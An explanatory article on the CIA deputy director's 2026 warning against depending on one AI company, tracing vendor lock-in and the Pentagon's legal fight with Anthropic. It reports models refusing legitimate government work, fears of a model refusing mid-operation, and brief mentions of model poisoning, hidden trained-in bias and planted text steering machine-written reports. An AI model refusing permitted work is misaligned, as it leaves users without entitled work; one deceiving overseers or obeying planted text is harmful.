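# The CIA deputy director's warning against dependence on a single AI company

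## How an intelligence agency comes to depend on an AI company

On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said the agency "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain its use of artificial intelligence, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). A company can constrain a spy agency because agencies mostly rent the most capable AI systems from the few firms that make them. An agency becomes more dependent on a company, and finds it harder to leave, with each stage: a contract, an installation, a security approval, and then the daily habits of the people who use the product.

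### Why agencies rent

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Its maker trains it on huge amounts of text and other data until it can write, summarise, translate, program and carry out multi-step tasks. The result is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) lists among the frontier models Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI. It also reports that the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China. An American agency wary of Chinese suppliers therefore has a handful of companies to choose from.

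Building a rival is expensive because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars in data, computing power and talent, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 specialised chips, the usual size for frontier computing in 2026, has a capital cost of $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

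The US government could find such sums, but skilled people are harder to find. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments that draws on public-sector projects in Singapore and Switzerland, warns that losing one lead architect can set a frontier project back by months or even years. Hardware also fails often at this scale. Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. The finished model is soon outdated, since the big commercial vendors replace theirs within months to roughly a year. Woodward and Rogoyski add that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a determined state can always build a model as good as last year's. Such a model would still put an intelligence agency at a disadvantage, because its adversaries may be using this year's.

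Lu and colleagues describe a range of arrangements between renting a model and building one from scratch, with control rising along with cost. At the cheap end, a government pays for each request it sends to a model on the vendor's computers. For more control, it can lease a dedicated copy inside a cloud it has approved, or license a vendor's base model and train it further on its own files. It can also take an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes the trained parameters, and run it without the maker's cooperation, so no vendor can switch that copy off. But Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that published weights are useful only to a buyer with its own chips, machine-learning staff, tests and monitoring, which most buyers lack. An intelligence agency is more likely than most to have them, though it would still have to accept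 any gap in performance between the open model and the best closed one.

So agencies rent AI from companies. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen describes the United States as a large customer for a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Nguyen was the first chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

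### From the contract to the analyst's screen

Economists use the term lock-in when a buyer cannot leave a supplier without high cost or long delay. The switching cost is the money, time and performance lost in replacing one supplier's product with another's. In an intelligence agency, lock-in and switching costs grow with every step between the vendor and the analyst.

Dependence starts with the contract, under which a vendor supplies a model or service, either directly or through other companies. In November 2024, SiliconANGLE (2024) described a chain in which Anthropic made the Claude model, Amazon's cloud ran it, and the data-analysis company Palantir delivered it to US defence and intelligence customers inside its own software platform. A customer at the end of that chain depends on three companies, and replacing the model may require help from the platform's owner. *The Pentagon Has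 a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) uses for intelligence and targeting. Taxpayers paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it back to the military. The system holds the military's data and AI models from several companies. A buyer in this position could be unable to leave the platform even with a choice of models.

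The next step is installing the AI on a classified network, a government network that may carry secret material and is separate from the public internet. Secret work has to run there, whereas most commercial AI runs on computers that the vendor controls and receives requests over the internet. The United States sorts sensitive information into three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, as DW explains, and a cloud service needs a separate accreditation before it may hold the Pentagon's secret data. In 2024 only a limited number of companies had that accreditation, including Palantir and Amazon.

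This gate can leave an agency with far fewer suppliers for classified work than it has contracts. In February 2026 the Pentagon had access to four frontier models, but only Claude was available on its classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified systems.

An agency also can't run a system on its networks until the system has an authority to operate, a formal security approval. This favors the approved product, which the agency can use while a competitor waits. Estimates of the wait vary with what they cover. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported, citing sources familiar with the matter, that the military might need three months or longer to regain a tool as powerful as Claude on its classified networks. Joe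 Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated in Air Force Times (2026) that certifying a replacement for an existing system would take 12 to 18 months. Both estimates are for the military, and the CIA runs its own approvals.

The last step brings the model into the software where analysts already work. Ellis described AI "coworkers" inside the CIA's analytics platforms that would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. The agency is then also using the other parts of a working service, which Taboga lists: software that assembles the model's instructions and calls it repeatedly, connections to databases and other tools, search systems that supply current information, the hardware, and guarantees about security and support. Users add libraries of prompts that work, access permissions, accumulated conversations, and tests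 tuned to one model's behaviour. Little of this transfers easily to a competitor.

In March 2026, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using Claude. Sources told Air Force Times that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, whose prompts and workflows relied on Anthropic's coding tool. Developers stood to lose the agents (AI programs that carry out multi-step tasks) they had built to sift through large amounts of data, and some staff went back to querying datasets by hand in Excel. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining its users takes much longer. This is consistent with Saunders's 12 to 18 months, because most of the delay comes from the approvals, the surrounding software and the people.

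Customers do escape this kind of lock-in when the gain is large enough. Taboga reports that Lindy, a start-up, moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can change models with little effort, the share of traffic going to the closed models of the four leading US laboratories fell from 62 per cent in January 2026 to 23 per cent in July. But a start-up can switch more easily than an intelligence agency, because it does not have to get a new model onto a classified network or wait for an authority to operate. The Pentagon has tried to make switching easier for its own systems. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered managers to buy systems with replaceable components, documented well enough for an outside company to connect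 a new part without the main contractor's help.

### Usage policies, lawful use and designations

Commercial models come with a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with them. If the vendor writes these rules into a contract, they bind a government customer like any other term. Anthropic's policy, for instance, ruled out mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Under the alternative standard, called "any lawful use," the government may use a model for whatever the law permits, with no further limits from the vendor. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gave officials 180 days to put the standard into every Pentagon contract for AI services. This requirement covers the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, but not the CIA.

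Officials defend the standard on practical grounds. They told Axios that the military cannot argue with a supplier over individual operations, before or after the fact. The constitutional argument for the standard is that elected governments, not companies, should decide what soldiers and spies may do. But someone has to decide what counts as "lawful", often in secret and in areas where Congress has not legislated for the technology. Nguyen asks whether that should be the AI lab, the executive branch on its own reading of the law, the courts or Congress, and finds the question unresolved. In day-to-day work, a contract that permits any lawful use leaves the decision mostly to the government's own lawyers.

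A government that cannot agree terms with a vendor can go much further than declining to renew the contract. It can designate the vendor a supply-chain risk, which is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems and can bar that supplier from contracts. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) explained that companies working with the Pentagon would then have to certify that they did not use the product in their workflows. When the Pentagon moved to designate Anthropic in early 2026, Hegseth implied that anyone doing business with the military would have to stop dealing with the company, while Anthropic maintained that the statute covered only the use of Claude within Pentagon contracts. Under either interpretation, the government's own users also lose the product.

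### Five ways access can fail

An agency can lose the use of a model in at least five ways. The examples here are invented.

1. The contract forbids a use. An analyst wants to run a model over the location data of people in Ohio, and the agency's lawyers find that the contract excludes domestic surveillance.
2. The model itself refuses a task. An officer asks for a summary of a captured manual on nerve agents and gets a polite refusal, although the contract allows the work.
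3. The vendor withdraws or alters the service. A company retires the version that an agency uses to translate intercepted Farsi, and the new version makes more mistakes.
4. A government order cuts the service off. A trade ministry suspends supply of a vendor's newest models while it reviews them, and the agency loses them overnight.
5. The vendor suffers an outage or goes out of business. A data centre loses power on the night of a coup.

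Contract terms and refusals are easy to confuse because both may reflect the same vendor's views about dangerous work. Lawyers can remove a contract clause quickly, but preventing a refusal requires changing the model's training or the filters around it. Anthropic built a separate set of models for classified work, Claude Gov, and advertised that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The company probably would not have advertised this unless its ordinary models had been refusing legitimate work.

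An agency's exposure to a vendor's withdrawal depends largely on where the model runs. Lu and colleagues warn that a vendor may change its prices, alter a system's performance or suspend service without warning, and an agency that sends its requests to the vendor's computers has no technical defence. A copy inside a classified network is safer. In April 2026 Anthropic told an appeals court that it had no view into its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, no technical control over them and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company had an interest in arguing this, but the claim fits how such networks work. The agency still needs the vendor to supply a newer model when its copy becomes outdated. President Trump's memorandum on AI in the national security agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires agencies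 to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

A government order can force a vendor to withdraw a model even if the vendor wants to keep supplying it. Woodward and Rogoyski call this a withdrawal that the provider cannot fix. The model's maker has to comply, so customers who reach the same model through different cloud companies lose it together. A second model from a different maker would cover the gap if the order named one company, but not if it applied to every model above a certain level of capability. The second case would be a common-cause loss, in which a single event removes several suppliers at once.

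Outages and business failures can also interrupt an agency's access to AI. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier laboratories commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn, although they think a failing laboratory is more likely to be bought than to close. A thriving vendor can also run short of computing capacity. Taboga reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscriptions soon after it released its Kimi K3 model because demand exceeded what its computers could handle. If two rival laboratories rent computers from the same cloud company, one fault can take both offline. Lu and colleagues therefore advise governments to diversify their chips, technical experts and energy suppliers as well as their software vendors.

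## What Michael Ellis said in April 2026

Ellis warned about the "whims of a single company" in a speech that was mostly about how much AI the CIA intends to use. He spoke in Washington at a summit on AI and intelligence run by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit concerned with technology and national security. More than 700 people attended, according to SCSP's *AI+ Intelligence*. Defense One reported that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025. Politico, in an article reposted by the blog Simple News Channel, wrote that the agency had tested 300 projects on tasks such as translation and processing large datasets, though testing them does not mean the agency relies on them.

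The AI "coworkers" are a bigger commitment. Ellis expected to have them in all of the agency's analytic platforms "within the next couple of years". Within a decade, he expected officers to manage teams of AI agents and the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner". He added that people would still make the key decisions and that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Liberty Nation's *CIA Boasts an Intelligence Report Has Been Written by AI* mocked that assurance because the same coworkers are to help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an assessment. The objection is also relevant to dependence on a vendor. An agency can replace a translation tool and check the new one against the old, but if a model helps draft conclusions, changing vendors may change the conclusions too, and analysts will have to relearn which mistakes to look for.

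A year earlier Ellis had sounded more relaxed about suppliers. In May 2025, in his first public appearance as deputy director, he told the Association of Former Intelligence Officers that it was time to start "taking full advantage" of American industry, which meant getting private technology to CIA officers faster. The text the association published (AFIO, 2025) praises Elon Musk, who had visited headquarters the month before, but contains no warning about companies. In April 2026 Ellis was still trying to attract suppliers, and the agency had announced a faster purchasing process in February, as Bloomberg Law's *CIA Looks to Speed Up Access to New Tech* (2026) reported. But he now set the condition that suppliers would not choose what the CIA did with their products.

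### Ellis's career

Ellis, a lawyer, clerked for two federal judges after Yale Law School and later became general counsel of the House intelligence committee, worked in the White House Counsel's Office and directed intelligence programmes at the National Security Council, according to the CIA. Late in Donald Trump's first term he became the top lawyer at the National Security Agency. The Biden administration sidelined him when it took office, and the Pentagon's inspector general later found "no improper influence" in his appointment, The Washington Times (2025) reported. Outside government he was a visiting fellow at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and represented commercial space companies through his own law firm. He then became general counsel of Rumble, a video platform and cloud provider popular among conservatives, before joining the CIA's leadership in February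 2025.

In autumn 2025 Ellis also temporarily became the CIA's chief lawyer while remaining deputy director. Newser's *CIA Deputy Director Appoints Himself Top Lawyer* (2025), which summarised a New York Times report, quoted the legal ethicist Stephen Gillers of New York University calling the arrangement "bizarre". Gillers objected that Ellis could not properly advise himself on whether his own policy actions were lawful. The Senate confirmed Joshua Simmons as the new general counsel in January 2026 (CIA, 2026), so Ellis no longer held both posts when he gave the speech.

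The episode is still relevant to his argument because an any-lawful-use contract leaves so much to the agency's own lawyers, and for about three months the official who helped set the agency's policy also led those lawyers.

### The wording

Defense One had a reporter at the summit, but its short quotation ends at the word "company". The rest of the sentence, about constraining the agency's use of AI, is the reporter's summary, as is the statement that the CIA was looking to diversify across several vendors to preserve its operational freedom.

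Legal Tech Monitor published a longer version by Joseph Raczynski, a technologist who heard the speech. In his account, Ellis refused to let a company's whims "deprive CIA from using AI tools". After an ellipsis, Raczynski quotes Ellis warning against "the trap of thinking that a single company possesses a significant advantage". Politico quoted a different line, in which Ellis said the agency would not allow private companies to "dictate how and when the CIA will make lawful use of their technologies".

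Some of these quotations are better supported than others. Two listeners independently recorded the "whims" phrase, but the "dictate" line comes only from Politico and the line about advantage only from Raczynski. Raczynski is enthusiastic and slightly careless. He reports that the CIA doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, then lists this in a table as a 200 per cent increase rather than 100. SCSP posted videos of the summit on YouTube, but its written recap, *AI+Intelligence Summit*, omits the remarks about companies.

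None of these accounts quotes Ellis as saying that the CIA must not become "captive" to one company. "Captive" fairly paraphrases his worry about depending on one supplier, but it does not fit his complaint about suppliers' rules well, because a company can restrict even a customer who is free to switch suppliers.

A vendor would "constrain" the CIA if its usage policy ruled out some tasks, and "deprive" it if the agency lost the model altogether. In early 2026 Anthropic had only constrained the agency, by refusing to ease its usage policy. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, so if the CIA lost Claude that spring, the immediate cause was his order.

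### Three separate claims

Ellis made a claim about authority, described a purchasing strategy and assessed the market, and a person could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Ellis's claim about authority is that the government should decide how to use a model within the law. Hegseth's January order took the same position, but it did not bind the CIA. Ellis spoke of "private companies" in the plural, so the rule would apply to every supplier. A single company that accepted any lawful use would fully meet this demand, and adding more suppliers would not help if they all prohibited mass surveillance.

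"Whims" is a loaded word for what Anthropic did. A whim is a sudden change of mind, but Defense One described a company that declined to change its rules when a customer asked. Politico's account is less favourable to Anthropic, saying the company "tried to set contractual limits" on lethal attacks and mass surveillance. The accounts differ on who was asking for something new. Ellis could reply that this hardly matters to an intelligence officer, because an old rule blocks an operation as effectively as a new one, and a company can rewrite its own policy next year. That reply is reasonable, but it applies to every vendor with a usage policy, and buying from more of them does not solve the problem.

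The purchasing strategy is to buy from several vendors. This protects the agency against problems that affect one company, such as a dispute or a bankruptcy, and strengthens its bargaining position because it can reject terms it dislikes and use another vendor. But the other vendor has to offer different terms, and its product has to be ready for use before the agency needs it. Defense One reported that the CIA was "looking to diversify", but the published accounts don't show how far the agency had got.

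Ellis judged that no company is far ahead of the others. If he is right, analysts lose little when they switch models. If he is wrong, using several companies still protects the CIA against dependence on one, but its work suffers whenever it uses a weaker model. His wording leaves open whether he meant that no company leads now or that no lead lasts. Any approved model will do if no company leads, but if leads are real and short, the CIA has to keep switching to the best model, and a slow approval process would remove much of the benefit.

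In the same speech, Ellis also said that whoever makes the most of the best models will have "enormous power". In September 2026, he told a cybersecurity conference that competition in cyber operations would depend on "who has the superior technology", MeriTalk reported. This does not strictly contradict his remark about advantage, because he was talking at the conference about rivalry between countries, and the earlier remark concerned companies that sell to the CIA. But if small differences between models can decide a contest with China, the CIA can't dismiss the same differences between two American vendors' models.

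Earlier that week, Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, a consortium for securing critical software, built around an unreleased model that the company said had already found thousands of vulnerabilities. Defense One pointed out that Ellis did not mention the project. The CIA runs hacking operations and would presumably want such a model, but in April only Anthropic was known to have one, which would make it harder for the agency to avoid depending on a single company.

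### What he left out

Ellis did not name any AI company, describe any contract or identify the models that the CIA runs. He had also named no models in July 2025, when he told The Washington Times (2025) that the agency had "in-house capabilities" and was bringing models "onto the high side", meaning its secret networks. In a speech on 30 June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe listed Amazon, Google and Dell among the companies whose leaders he had invited to the agency (CIA, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, 2026). These invitations do not show that the CIA has contracts with the companies, and Ratcliffe did not name the AI models that his officers use.

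An intelligence agency has good reason for this silence, since a foreign service that knew which model the CIA used could study its weaknesses. But it also means outsiders cannot judge how exposed the agency was. If the CIA's analysts relied heavily on Claude in early 2026, Ellis was describing a problem he was already dealing with, but if they hardly used it, he was drawing a lesson from the Pentagon's trouble.

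"Several vendors" is also vague. The CIA might keep two companies' models ready for the same job, so that one can take over if the other fails. Or it might use one company's model for translation and another's for coding, which would spread spending across companies but leave each task dependent on a single supplier.

### The first AI-generated report

Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Accounts differ on how much people contributed to it. SCSP, which hosted the speech, called the report "AI-assisted". Defense One wrote that the agency used AI to generate it, and Politico called it "autonomous". The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which credited Politico, called it "fully autonomous". Eight days after the speech, Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written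 without humans* (2026) described it as written "without human involvement".

Later accounts made stronger claims about the AI's role, and none of them quoted Ellis in support. Ujasusi Blog's *CIA’s First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026) made the strongest claim, that there was "no human analyst driving the production pipeline", but it also assumes that a human reviewed the result. The evidence shows at most that a model produced the text of a report. How much people did before and after is unknown outside the agency. According to Ujasusi Blog, officials would not reveal the report's topic, classification or readership, or which model was used.

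Raczynski calls the report a milestone for the Directorate of Operations, a detail missing from the news coverage. Officers in that branch recruit and run human sources and write up what they say, and analysts elsewhere in the agency assess it. If Raczynski is right about the branch, the report may have been a write-up of collected information. That would be easier for a language model than judging, say, China's intentions, and a smaller step than the headlines implied. The CIA was already using generative AI for a related purpose in its Osiris tool, which summarises publicly available material for all 18 US intelligence agencies.

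Ujasusi Blog raises three objections to machine-written reports. A model may invent a source document that looks exactly like a real one. Its reasoning is opaque, whereas the intelligence community's analytic standards require sources, confidence levels and alternative explanations that a reader can trace. An adversary may also plant text in the material the model reads to steer its conclusions.

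A second company's model would help with some of these problems. It might catch an invented document, since two models are unlikely to make up the same one. It would do little about opacity, which all large language models share, and planted text could fool both models. The blog also predicts that within two years foreign services will learn to recognise American machine-written reports by their phrasing and structure. It gives no evidence for this, but if it is right, a service's reports will be harder to recognise if it writes them with several models instead of one.

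### How the press connected the remark with Anthropic

Defense One noted that Ellis had not singled out Anthropic, but placed his remark directly after a summary of the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Politico called the "dictate" line "an indirect swipe" at Anthropic, and The Decoder called it an indirect shot. Cointelegraph's *CIA to integrate AI co-workers to process intelligence, catch spies* mentioned that a US appeals court had refused the day before to pause Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk.

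The connection to Anthropic is an inference, though a strong one. Anthropic was then fighting the government in court over limits on the use of its model, and the dispute centred on the phrase "lawful use". With his legal background, Ellis would have known how his audience would hear it. But nothing in the coverage shows that Anthropic had ever refused a request from the CIA, or that the two had quarrelled.

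Politico's second, weaker inference was about politics. Trump and Ratcliffe had promised to root out what they regard as a left-wing slant in intelligence analysis. Hegseth had called Anthropic "woke", and Trump had said that "left-wing nut jobs" ran it. Politico suggested that future arguments over political bias in intelligence might focus on the AI that helps to write it, but acknowledged that Ellis did not explicitly address the subject. He had dealt with a related matter in February 2026, when, according to the CIA (2026), he led an internal review that agreed with an outside board's findings against 19 past intelligence products, which Ratcliffe then retracted or ordered revised. A slanted model would be a different problem from losing access to one, because the agency would still have the model and might not notice the slant. Having several vendors would help somewhat, since analysts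 could put the same question to two models and compare the answers.

Ujasusi Blog, which covers intelligence with a focus on East Africa, took the remark as evidence of a structural problem, namely that the ethical rules, commercial priorities and legal position of the few firms with the best models "can change overnight". It interpreted the announcement of the AI-written report as "partly a capability demonstration and partly as leverage", a signal to vendors that the CIA had other options. The evidence for this interpretation is thin. The report would show that the CIA could do without Anthropic only if another company's model had written it, and the agency has not disclosed which model did. The plan to use several vendors is more plausible as leverage, because it makes clear to every supplier that it has competitors.

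The blog also discusses what the speech means for African services, and labels this part as inference. It predicts that the intelligence services of Tanzania, Kenya and South Africa will lack the computing power, models and auditing methods to match the CIA within this decade, so they will rent commercial models and take on the dependence that the CIA is trying to escape. It argues that they must give up either the capability or some of their sovereignty.

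That choice is a little too stark, because a service can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, though it would need some of the chips and staff that, according to the blog, these services lack. But the comparison does show that the CIA has an advantage Ellis could take for granted, because its likely suppliers are American companies, subject to American law and to a government that wants the CIA to have their products. A Kenyan service that bought from three of those companies would be following his advice, but a single export order from Washington could still cut it off from all three.

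## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Reporters linked Ellis's remark to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which began in autumn 2025 as an argument over the wording of a contract. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). This August ruling by Judge Rita Lin contains the most detailed public account of the events. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 its AI office awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Until early 2026, Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks.

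The usage policy for this work was looser than the public one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon had worked under these two limits for about two years without calling them a danger. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

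When the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, another of its platforms, it told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026.

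Anthropic gave a different reason for each of the two limits. On weapons, it said Claude was not yet reliable enough to take people out of the decision, and a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing law before AI could combine scattered records into a "comprehensive picture of any person's life", a phrase Froman quotes in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*. Better engineering could remove the objection about weapons, but it would strengthen the one about surveillance, because a more capable model is a better tool for surveillance.

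### The Maduro raid

In early January 2026, US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir, which supplied Claude to the military, whether the operation had used the model. Anthropic called the question routine, but Palantir and the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to their access to Claude, according to *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026).

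Michael said on a podcast in March that he had imagined the software going down, or "some refusal" by the model, during the next such raid. When he raised this with Hegseth, he said, it was "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" to find the Pentagon "so dependent on a software provider without another alternative". He also worried that a rogue developer might "poison the model" to make it mislead the military.

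The evidence that Anthropic meant to interfere is thin. Lin examined what appears to be the same episode, although her ruling names neither Maduro nor Palantir. She found no evidence of whether the Anthropic executive had asked about Claude's competence, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. Michael identified no step the company took to stop the use, and before the designation Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to it.

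Michael's fear did not depend on Anthropic's motives. With only one approved model, an accidental failure would have left the troops just as exposed. He imagined two failures, an outage and a refusal. The contract clause the Pentagon was demanding would not have prevented either, but a second working model would have helped with both. Michael approached OpenAI, xAI and Google to get one because, he said, "I need redundancy".

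### The ultimatum and the president's order

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said the Pentagon had many other vendors that would never hold a veto over it. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's alarm about having no alternative, unless Hegseth meant companies with contracts and Michael meant models ready for use on classified networks.

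Hegseth gave Anthropic until the afternoon of 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, because the first treats the company as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

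Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump posted on Truth Social that he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights. He directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies "like the Department of War" six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, writing that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". He forbade anyone doing business with the military to conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

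The words "whims" and "dictate" in Ellis's published quotations had also appeared in these posts six weeks earlier, which makes it more likely that he had Anthropic in mind.

The two orders also covered uses of Claude that had nothing to do with combat. In her March ruling, reposted online as *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, Lin noted that they would stop the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website and bar a company whose customer service chatbot ran on Claude from working as a defence contractor.

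After the announcement, Michael signed a four-page memorandum on 2 March, and Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The next day, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify targets.

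### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth designated Anthropic twice, under separate statutes that send challenges to different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. This is why one designation could lose effect while the other remained in force.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Title 10 of the US Code, a provision that Congress passed after concerns raised in 2010 | Title 41, from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
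| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What an agency may do | exclude the supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | bar the supplier from the agency's own contracts and subcontracts |
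| Where the supplier sues | federal district court (here, Northern California) | the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Latest ruling | unlawful (27 August 2026) | lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |

Both laws require the official to find that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no "less intrusive measures" are reasonably available. Neither gives the defence secretary power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' private business. Lin found that Hegseth's ban on all commerce with Anthropic had no basis in Section 3252.

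Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's commercial ban and the Section 3252 designation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that she rejected the "Orwellian notion" that the government may brand an American company a potential saboteur for disagreeing with it. Her injunction still allowed the Pentagon to change suppliers by ordinary means.

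Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the Section 4713 designation while the case went on. Three judges refused on 8 April, the day before Ellis spoke. They accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Metz in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtained AI in wartime. Instead of granting the pause, they set a fast timetable for the case.

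In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by penalizing it without a prior hearing. She also found that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. A week later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026), Michael wrote that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk". His claim had a legal basis, because Lin's ruling did not affect the Section 4713 designation.

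The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by all the court's active judges instead of a panel of three. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the start of December, the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under Section 4713, while Lin's ruling blocked the president's order and the other designation. The government was expected to appeal her ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

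### Is a vendor's influence over its model a security risk?

For an intelligence agency, the most useful disagreement between the two courts was about what a vendor can do to a model the customer already holds. Michael alleged in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. Lin found that by August the government had backed away from this claim and no longer disputed that Anthropic had no access to models it had already delivered. To change Claude's behaviour, Anthropic has to train and deliver a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it.

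The government then argued that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", during training, to reflect its own moral judgments. Lin did not say this was impossible, but the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose workings outsiders cannot read. The only remaining reason to treat Claude differently was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael's memorandum had based largely on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The Pentagon also had not explained why its tests would miss a hidden bias.

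Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), noted that Anthropic acknowledges training Claude to follow a written "constitution" of values and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas also cited a recent dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. He concluded that these facts together left the Pentagon uncertain whether the model would perform when needed. In a passage quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he called it a "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause military operations to fail.

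The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the statutes. A company that trains a model to refuse an order has, in a literal sense, designed it to deny the user a function. Under Section 4713, "any person" who might "manipulate" a product in this way could be a risk, whereas Section 3252 requires an "adversary", which Lin understood to mean a hostile party.

Katsas's reasoning is persuasive about refusals in general. A refusal creates the same problem for a commander who depends on a model whether its maker was malicious or merely cautious, and no tests can cover every situation in a war. But the evidence about Anthropic is weaker. The refusals that the government's lawyers repeatedly cited in California occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude rather than the version for national security work. Anthropic worked with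 the agency to fix the problem. Michael himself wrote in a memorandum that the contract "clearly permitted" Claude's use in the overseas operation.

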